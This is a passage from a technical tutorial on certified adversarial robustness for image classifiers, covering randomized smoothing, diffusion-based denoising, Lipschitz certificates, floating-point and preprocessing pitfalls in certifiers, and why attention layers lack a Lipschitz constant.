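If $p_c(x) = p$, then $a_c$ equals 1 on a set of noise values with total probability $p$. The expectation is largest when this set is the half-space $u \cdot Z \ge -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which contains the noise values furthest along $u$. Its maximum is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is the reciprocal of this maximum, so by the chain rule the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$ is at most 1. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ scales all distances by $\sigma$, so the bound becomes $1/\sigma$.

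The proof does not require the model to be continuous. Goodfellow's staircase network, for example, has no Lipschitz constant, but its smoothed version still satisfies the bound.

The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ makes large radii possible because it accounts for how slowly scores near 1 change. The slope of $p_c$ is at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/\sigma$, and only a score near 0.5 can change that fast. Applying this bound to every score would limit the radius to $1.25\sigma$, even for a class that wins every vote.

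### From votes to a radius

Let $A$ be the most likely class under noise and $B$ the runner-up. A change $\delta$ to the image lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. The vote therefore cannot change within the radius of Cohen and colleagues,

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The divisor is 2, as it is for a classifier with a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class, rather than $\sqrt2$. If only $p_A$ is known, $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, and using this bound in place of $p_B$ gives the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

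With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. If the runner-up's probability were known to be at most 0.02, the same image would get a radius of 0.83.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius. For any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $R$, some classifier has the same probabilities at $x$ but a different majority vote at $x + \delta$. With two classes, this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. A real network isn't linear, so its smoothed version may well be robust beyond $R$, but proving that would take more information about the network.

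### The procedure

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues bound it from a sample of votes:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ from the count, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

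The second step needs new copies because reusing the first ones would give too high an estimate for a class that won the first count partly by luck. If the class receives 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.900 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.64. With the same share of votes from 1,000 copies, the bound drops to 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

CLEVER has to estimate a maximum, whereas smoothing only has to estimate an average of zeros and ones. The standard confidence bound for such an average holds for every model.

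The number of votes limits the certified radius. If all $n$ votes agree, the best lower bound on $p_A$ at confidence $1 - \alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. At 99.9% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.001.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
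| 100,000 | 0.999931 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | $4.35\sigma$ |

A model that gives every image the same answer is robust at any distance, but 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most $3.81\sigma$ for it. (Cohen and colleagues say that about 100,000 votes certify $4\sigma$, but the formula gives about 218,000.) Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise.

### What the confidence level covers

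The 99.9% confidence level applies to the random noise drawn in one run on one image. In each run, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the majority vote can change. On 1,000 test images, it would issue at most one false certificate on average. The guarantee no longer holds if someone runs the procedure repeatedly on the same image and keeps the largest radius.

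The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. In practice, the classifier samples a small number of copies and abstains if the leading class is not far enough ahead. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winner of the ideal vote, but may bring the vote close enough to a tie to make the classifier abstain. On ordinary ImageNet images, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

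A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. A certificate with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, on a consumer graphics card.

### Making an ordinary classifier tolerate the noise

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier still recognizes noisy images. In high dimension, the noise is much larger than the change it protects against. For an ImageNet photograph with $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Ordinary training images contain no such noise, so a classifier trained on them usually fails on noisy images.

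Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of their classifiers was higher than the accuracy of the earlier smoothed classifiers under attack. Since certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, this shows that the new classifiers are more robust, not just easier to certify.

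Neither method helps someone who has to use a model as it is. In 2020 Salman and different colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of the existing classifier. The theorem applies to the two networks together as the base classifier, so a poor denoiser lowers the vote shares but doesn't invalidate the certificate. With a denoiser trained for the purpose, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 was only 14%.

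Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their training teaches them to do so at many noise levels. At step $t$, the model expects an image of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,Z,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Multiplying the smoothed classifier's input $x + \sigma Z$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives exactly this form if

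$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

Diffusion models use colour values from $-1$ to $1$, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1.0, which matches the step where $\alpha_t = 1/2$.

From there, generating an image would take many more steps, each of which adds a little new noise. Carlini and colleagues stop after one step and use the model's first estimate of the clean image. This saves hundreds of runs per noisy copy, and standard classifiers are more accurate on these one-step estimates. Carlini and colleagues argue that accuracy is lower with more steps because the first step already has all the information about the original image, and later steps can only destroy some of it.

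The next table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, then certified accuracy, both in percent. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy among the earlier smoothing methods that Carlini and colleagues list.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 / 49 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 57.0 |
| 1.0 | 57 / 37 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 44.6 |
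| 2.0 | 57 / 19 | 60.0 / 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3.0 | 44 / 12 | 60.0 / 13.1 | 23.4 |

The diffusion model helps most at small radii. The paper claims an improvement at every radius up to 2, but its own results put an earlier ensemble slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. Larger radii need more noise, and the denoiser then has to guess more of the image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals

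$$x + \sigma\,(Z - \hat Z),$$

where $\hat Z$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Any error in that estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by $\sigma$. They retrain the classifier on the noise that confuses it most, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This gives up part of the original advantage, because the classifier no longer stays as it was.

### Compared with 1-Lipschitz networks

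At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead of the largest 1-Lipschitz network.

| | Smoothing with a diffusion model | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| Guarantee | holds with a stated confidence, typically 99.9% | certain, given a correct bound |
| Network runs per certificate | 10,000 | 1 |
| Parameters | 552 million (denoiser) and 305 million (classifier) | 2 billion |
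| Training | none, uses existing models | from scratch |

Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 random images, so their certified accuracy is uncertain by about three points either way, which is small compared with the 32-point gap between the two methods. The comparison still isn't fair, because the smoothed model benefited from extra training data and LipNeXt had only ImageNet. Smoothing also leads at smaller radii. It certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, and those certificates also cover radius 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

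In an appendix to the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues compare the two approaches but give no side-by-side accuracies. They argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing the rate would take many more noisy copies. The second claim is too strong. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$, and doubling the number of votes restores it. In the example with 90,300 votes, the same change would reduce the radius from 0.641 to 0.636. But no number of votes brings the failure probability to zero, so an application that needs certainty needs a deterministic method.

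Their objection to the amount of computation is more serious. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, which is also why most smoothing papers test at most 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and classifier process 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Unlike a 1-Lipschitz network, smoothing needs many runs even to classify an image without certifying it, which makes it a poor fit for a system that must respond immediately.

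*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid most of the sampling by calculating how the noise affects a linear approximation of the network. It reports nearly ten times faster certification and much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, for example, certified accuracy at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3 rises from 29.2% to 81.0%. However, a linear approximation made at the image may be poor for noisy copies far from it. An approximate vote probability is also not a lower bound, so the new radii are certificates only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

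### Choosing the noise for each image

More noise allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognizable, and the best noise level $\sigma$ differs from image to image. Picking the best $\sigma$ for each input would break the proof, because an attacker's altered image might get a different $\sigma$, and the certificate doesn't cover a vote taken with different noise.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed model to choose $\sigma$ from a short list, and certify that choice the same way they certify the predicted class. If the choice of $\sigma$ is certified to radius 0.8 and the class to radius 1.1, the final radius is 0.8, the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the total. The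 second model adds about 60% to the computation. On CIFAR-10, they report relative improvements of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1 over earlier input-dependent methods.

### Small radii in the $\ell_\infty$ norm

All of these radii except the $\ell_1$ figures are Euclidean. An $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt d$, and for Gaussian smoothing the vote probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger one. Changing every colour value by slightly more than $R/\sqrt d$ gives a perturbation with Euclidean length greater than $R$, and Cohen and colleagues proved that some classifier with the same probabilities changes its vote under that perturbation.

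Covering a shift of 8/255 on an ImageNet photograph requires an $\ell_2$ radius of about 12. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius requires $\sigma$ to be at least 3.2, while pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No classifier can be expected to recognize a photograph under that much noise.

Salman and colleagues certified smaller $\ell_\infty$ shifts by converting their $\ell_2$ certificates. On ImageNet, they certified 38.2% of images at a radius of 1/255. On CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt d$ is only 55, they certified 68.2% at 2/255, compared with 63.6% for the best deterministic method in their comparison, which was designed for $\ell_\infty$. At 8/255, their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 24%.

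Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same image tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Enlarging an image from 56 to 224 pixels per side turns each pixel into a block of sixteen, and averaging each block divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times the $\sigma$, which gives four times the $\ell_2$ radius. Since $\sqrt d$ also grows by a factor of four, the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same. If $\sigma$ is fixed instead, the $\ell_\infty$ radius drops to a quarter.

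## Checking a certificate before relying on it

The proofs behind Lipschitz and smoothing certificates concern mathematical functions, but a program computes the radius that people rely on. A bug, a slightly low constant or a change of units can make this radius too large without any sign in the output. Five checks catch most of these faults, and the first to run requires no knowledge of how the certifier works.

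### Attack inside the certified radius

A single adversarial example closer than the certified radius shows that a certifier is unsound.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used attacks to show that the reference code for GloRo, the classifier with an extra class for abstaining, can certify images that are not robust. They trained an undefended MNIST network, which classified 98.45% of test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged. After enough rounds, the GloRo code computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small and reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified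 images, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images can be robust at that radius.

Even without an attack, the reported figure was suspicious because it was only 0.03 points below the network's ordinary accuracy, at a radius five times larger than the 0.3 that Tobler and colleagues use for their own MNIST network. The bug was in the step that rescales the vector during power iteration. Someone could exploit it by publishing a fragile model with such weights and inviting users to certify it themselves. Halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's is also a quick test of any certifier based on the product of norms, because the certified radii should stay the same.

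A certificate can be wrong even if attacks fail to find a counterexample. A second bug in the GloRo code caused it to certify any input with equal scores for all classes, at any radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Attacks that start from test images would miss this bug, because test images hardly ever produce exact ties. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by searching with gradient descent for an image whose scores were all zero.

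With a sound certifier, images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked remain unresolved. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3 with their own certifier, while 97.46% withstood every attack they tried. The gap is wider for a CIFAR-10 network that Murray (2026) tested at radius 0.141 in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. There, 46.1% of the images were certified and attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%, which leaves about 20.5% undecided. If the certified share exceeds the share that survives attack, at least one certificate is false.

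### Check how the constant was computed

Power iteration underestimates a layer's spectral norm if it stops early, which makes the certified radius too large. An error of 1% in each of 20 layers inflates the radius by about 22%. The image in the first worked example had a true certificate of 0.354. With this error the program would report 0.432, so the image would wrongly pass the test at 108/255 (0.424).

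This is tolerable during training, when the constant only steers the weights. For the final certificates, Tobler and colleagues replace power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values and so can't be smaller than the largest of them. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares every singular value, and repeating this makes the largest one dominate the sum:

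$$M_0 = W, \qquad M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k, \qquad \|W\|_2 \le \|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2^{k+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

The first layer of the earlier two-unit network has singular values 3 and 1, and Gram iteration gives 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006 as successive estimates of the larger one. Power iteration also came close to 3 within three rounds, but its values were below 3, so dividing by them is not safe.

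*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) proves that every step yields an upper bound and that convergence is usually almost quadratic. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are equal, because each step then only halves the error. This happens in orthogonal layers, where all the singular values are 1. Even so, 12 iterations on a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix give a bound of 1.0008, and an error of that size in each of twenty layers would reduce the certified radius by about 1.5%.

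The entries of $M_k$ can grow or shrink very fast, so programs rescale the matrix at every step and undo the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that if a program skips this last step, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The bound must also match how the network treats the edges of the image. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel's right neighbour from its left neighbour in a row of two pixels. If the edges wrap around, both neighbours are the same pixel, so the output is always zero and the norm is 0. With zeros beyond the edges, the norm is 1.

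A sound bound need not lower certified accuracy much. On the same MNIST network, the GloRo code reported 95.76% of images as robust, only 0.02 percentage points more than the certifier of Tobler and colleagues. But their program was slow, taking 20 minutes to bound the constants of a network for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and hours for CIFAR-10.

Other methods need the same scrutiny. SeqLip's figure for AlexNet and every CLEVER score are only estimates. LipSDP solvers stop within a numerical tolerance of a solution, so anyone relying on the bound should confirm that the final matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

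### Check the arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in the 16-bit format float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. Each operation therefore has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.05% in float16 and 0.000006% in float32. Rounding errors in either the certifier or the network can invalidate a certificate.

A third flaw in the GloRo code was of the first kind. If a network's weights were tiny, rounding gave it a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0, which made every radius infinite. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) searches systematically for adversarial examples that lie inside a certified radius only because of rounding. The paper recommends interval arithmetic, in which every operation returns a lower limit rounded down and an upper limit rounded up. Subtracting 0.1 from every radius is unreliable because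 the size of the error depends on the data and the model.

Randomized smoothing has the same weakness, and its stated confidence level does not account for it. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voracek and Hein (2023) constructed a case where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10.

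Tobler and colleagues removed rounding from the certifier by computing with exact fractions. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, and proved that the certifier never certifies an output that is not robust. To keep the fractions short, the program cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places during Gram iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof takes a few standard facts about norms as given. It also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

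Murray, one of the three authors, then looked for cases where this assumption makes the verified certifier wrong. His search starts from a test image and uses an attack to cross the decision boundary, then repeatedly halves the interval to find a point where rounding decides the class. From there it moves outwards to the furthest point whose certificate still reaches the boundary. The search found false certificates for the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Their radii were far too small to matter in practice in float32 but were larger in 16-bit formats, and some false certificates remained even in float64.

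Certificates can also be false at useful radii. Murray constructed adversarial variants of the three networks and tested them at radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. The exact-arithmetic certificates were wrong for 24, 204 and 370 test images respectively.

#### A certificate that allows for rounding

Because of the jumps due to rounding that Goodfellow pointed out, the network as executed is not Lipschitz, and the usual proof applies only to its exact counterpart. Murray connects the two by bounding the difference between their margins. Let $\hat m$ be the computed margin over one rival class, $L$ the cross-Lipschitz constant and $\varepsilon$ the radius. Let $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bound the effect of rounding on the margin at the image itself, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ its effect anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. The answer is certified if, for every rival,

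$$\hat m > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The proof goes from the computed margin at the original image to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the altered image, and finally to the computed margin at the altered image. It allows for rounding in the first and last steps because they relate computed margins to exact ones.

The error bounds are computed layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new rounding error, which grows with the number of inputs to the layer and the size of their values. The program also checks two inequalities per layer to confirm that no image in the ball causes an overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the number format (the largest float16 number is 65,504).

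These bounds assume the worst case for every rounding error. Before deployment, a user can tighten them by also running the network in float64 and measuring how far the float32 values deviate. The table gives certified robust accuracy in percent. EMNIST-ByClass is a set of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes.

| Network and $\ell_2$ radius | Exact arithmetic | float32, worst case | float32, with measurements |
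|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same design, so the network's size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have an average Euclidean length of about 29, compared with 11 for EMNIST, and longer inputs lead to more rounding error. The CIFAR-10 radius is also half as large. On average, the allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the allowance for the attacker's change, $L\varepsilon$, on CIFAR-10, but only 8% as large on EMNIST-ByClass.

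In float64, the new certifier certifies every image that the exact-arithmetic check does, but in float16 it certifies none on any network. The bound is useful only if the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the rounding error of one operation, is much less than 1. For the first CIFAR-10 layer in float16, this product is $3{,}072/2^{11} = 1.5$, so the program stops. For the first MNIST layer it is 0.38, which allows for errors of up to 47% in that layer alone. Errors that large would require almost every rounding to go the same way, so the failure to certify float16 networks does not show that they are fragile.

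The new certifier also cuts the computation time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds, because its Gram iteration does the large multiplications in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error.

Murray developed the theorems in conversation with ChatGPT and had Claude Code write the formal proofs for Rocq, a program that checks proofs step by step. Rocq rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them, but a person still has to check that the definitions and theorems express the intended claim, which Murray reports took many rounds. The proofs do not cover the Python code that issues the certificates. Murray tested that code against the earlier verified certifier and audited it by hand.

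The theory also assumes particular rounding rules. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces the smallest float32 numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks with separate code that follows those rules. A network deployed in TensorFlow would need slightly different error terms.

#### Low-precision training

Brau and colleagues warn that, because LipNeXt uses reduced precision, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A certificate depends only on the final weights, so training in low precision is a problem only if one assumes that those weights still have a norm of 1.

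Hu and colleagues correct LipNeXt's matrices after every epoch, but storing the result in 16 bits rounds every entry again, so the norms can still exceed 1. A network of 32 blocks multiplies by 96 such matrices. If rounding raised each norm to 1.002, the product of the norms would be 1.21, and the true certificates would be 17% smaller than the ones computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Bounding the norms of the weights exactly as the deployed network stores them avoids this error.

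Rounding of the network's intermediate values still needs a separate allowance. Murray's float16 analysis is too pessimistic for many processors, which multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32. He leaves this case to future work.

### Check the units and the preprocessing

Most image classifiers rescale their input before the first layer, commonly by subtracting a mean from every colour value and dividing by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes them four times larger. The Lipschitz constant of the complete model, measured from the original pixels, is then four times that of the network.

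Someone who certifies only the network and omits the rescaling factor will report a radius of 0.354, when the guarantee for the original image is 0.088. The image would appear to pass the tests at 36/255 and 72/255, but its certified radius is smaller than both. Attacks run on the rescaled image won't reveal the mistake, because their distances are in the same wrong units. To reveal it, the attacks have to start from the original pixels.

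| Preprocessing step | Effect on the $\ell_2$ constant |
|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed mean | none |
| Divide by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 in the three colours | multiplies it by up to $1/0.224 \approx 4.46$ |
| Convert the scale from 0–1 to −1–1 | doubles it |
| Copy each pixel into a block of 16 | multiplies it by 4 |
| Divide each image by its own standard deviation | no finite constant |
| Round the colour values, or compress the image as a JPEG | no finite constant |

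The second row uses the smallest of the three standard deviations because an attacker can put the whole change into one colour. Dividing by the image's own standard deviation fails because a nearly uniform image can have a standard deviation close to zero, so the division can greatly magnify tiny changes. If a model includes one of the last two steps, the certificate applies only to the image after that step. Smoothing avoids this problem if it adds the noise before any preprocessing.

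The same question applies to data other than images. Murray also certifies a classifier for particle-physics measurements at a radius of 0.1, after dividing each of the 28 measurements by its standard deviation. The radius therefore allows one measurement to change by a tenth of its standard deviation. Converting this to physical units requires the 28 standard deviations.

### Check that the claim matches the threat

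A correct certificate may still not cover the attack that concerns its user. A radius can be misread if its norm is ignored. On MNIST, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.0107. Papers on MNIST commonly test an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, which permits changes with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4.

Many realistic changes are too large for any current certificate in these norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, some examples are:

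| Change | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|
| Common test radius, 36/255 | 0.14 |
| Every colour value brighter by 0.05 | 2.8 |
| A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 | 4.3 |

The model may well give the same answer after a slight change in brightness, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Rotating the object, moving it or changing the camera angle also changes many pixels at once. Some researchers certify against other measures of change. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* mentions perceptual metrics, which are meant to match what people notice, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move across the image.

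A certificate describes the image the model received, which may not be the original. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that images an attacker has already altered can also receive certificates, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is clean. If the attacker can change an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the received image has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, then the model would have given the original image the same answer. Without a limit on the attacker's change, the certificate implies nothing about the original. The paper also notes that attackers can use certificates to guide their search.

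An attacker may be able to remove a certificate without changing the network's answer. With a Lipschitz certificate, moving the image by $\varepsilon$ can reduce the certified radius by up to $\varepsilon$. If the original image has a radius of 0.20 and the attacker moves it by 0.141, the radius can fall to 0.059, and a system that rejects images certified below 0.141 may reject this one. An original radius of at least $2\varepsilon$ prevents this. The attack matters where a rejection causes harm, for example by stopping a vehicle.

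Certified robust accuracy describes only the test set on which it was measured. A network whose predictions can be certified for 70% of CIFAR-10 test images may have far fewer certifiable predictions on photographs from another camera. Each certificate remains valid for its own image, so a deployed system should compute a new one for every input instead of relying on the test-set average.

### What a report of certified accuracy must state

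- The norm and the radius, in the units of the original input, with every preprocessing step.
- The test set, the number of images and how they were chosen.
- Accuracy on unaltered images, certified robust accuracy, and accuracy under a named attack at the same radius, all for the same model.
- Whether the certified share includes wrong answers. For the CIFAR-10 network that Murray tested, 46.1% of images had a certificate in exact arithmetic, but only 36.0% had a certificate and the correct answer.
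- The method that produced the Lipschitz constant, the number of iterations, and whether the result is a proven upper bound or an estimate.
- For smoothing, the noise level, the number of noisy copies, the confidence level and the share of abstentions.
- The number formats of the certifier and the deployed network, the software that runs them, and whether the radius allows for rounding in both.
- Which parts of the proof and the code a machine has checked, and under which assumptions.
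- The code and the weights, so that others can attack the certified images.

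## Why useful Lipschitz bounds are hard to get for transformers

Lipschitz certificates require every layer of the network to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, which underlie nearly all current language models and many image classifiers, normally contain two kinds of layer that lack one, self-attention and layer normalization. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in LipNeXt by using shifts instead of attention. Bounding an actual transformer requires limiting the inputs to these layers or changing the layers.

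### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer cuts its input into $n$ tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector $x_i$. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$f_i(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

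Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The vectors $W_Q x_i$, $W_K x_j$ and $W_V x_j$ are called queries, keys and values, and $k$ is the number of entries in a query. The score $s_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and the softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Multi-head attention runs several of these computations in parallel and combines the results.

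A linear layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, but attention computes the weights $P_{ij}$ from the same tokens it then averages, so its gain depends on the input.

Two tokens are enough to see the consequence. Let each token be a single number and set all three matrices to 1. If $x_1 = 0$, both of its scores are zero, so the first output is the plain average of the two tokens. With $x_2 = 100$ that average is 50. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the second token's score to 1 and its weight to 0.73, and the output jumps to 73. In general, the slope of the first output at $x_1 = 0$ is

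$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac12 + \frac{x_2^2}{4},$$

which is 0.75 for $x_2 = 1$, 25.5 for $x_2 = 10$ and 2,500.5 for $x_2 = 100$. The square appears because a larger $x_2$ makes the weights shift faster and also makes each shift move the output further.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm, unless one of its weight matrices is zero. Their proof sets one token to zero, so that it attends equally to all the others. The derivative at that input includes the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't change this result.

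### Bounds for tokens of limited length

If no token can be longer than some $R$, attention does have a Lipschitz constant, because a continuous slope has a maximum on a closed, bounded set. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for a single head the constant in Euclidean distance is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2 R^4(4n+1) + n}, \qquad A = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt k}.$$

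The bound grows with the square of the length of the token vectors and with the square root of the number of tokens. Language models use masked attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Its bound has $n + 1$ in place of $4n + 1$.

The square root comes from cases where many tokens attend to the same one. Suppose 100 tokens all attend almost entirely to one token, and $W_V$ is the identity. Moving that token by 0.1 moves 100 outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of 1.0. Castin and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ for layers whose $W_V$ is the identity, provided that $n$ is not astronomically large, which is always true in practice for BERT and GPT-2.

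For a photograph cut into 196 patches, with $\|W_V\|_2 = 1$ and $\|A\|_2R^2 = 100$, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is about 4,850. When $W_V$ is the identity, the true constant is at least about 100, because placing one token at zero and the others at opposite ends of a line of length $2R$ already gives a slope that large. Castin and colleagues also discuss a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens, but it grows exponentially with $R^2$ and is about $2 \times 10^{89}$ for the same layer.

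The softmax itself is not the cause of the trouble. Many papers assumed that its Lipschitz constant was 1, and Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is exactly 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm. If the softmax outputs are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its matrix of derivatives has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ therefore add up to

$$p_i(1-p_i) + p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j = 2p_i(1-p_i) \le \tfrac12.$$

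This proves the bound for $\ell_\infty$. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums and the bound also holds for $\ell_1$. A standard interpolation inequality then extends the bound to every $\ell_p$ norm in between. No smaller constant is possible, because the slope approaches 1/2 when two outputs are nearly equal and the rest are close to zero. Luo and colleagues independently found the same value.

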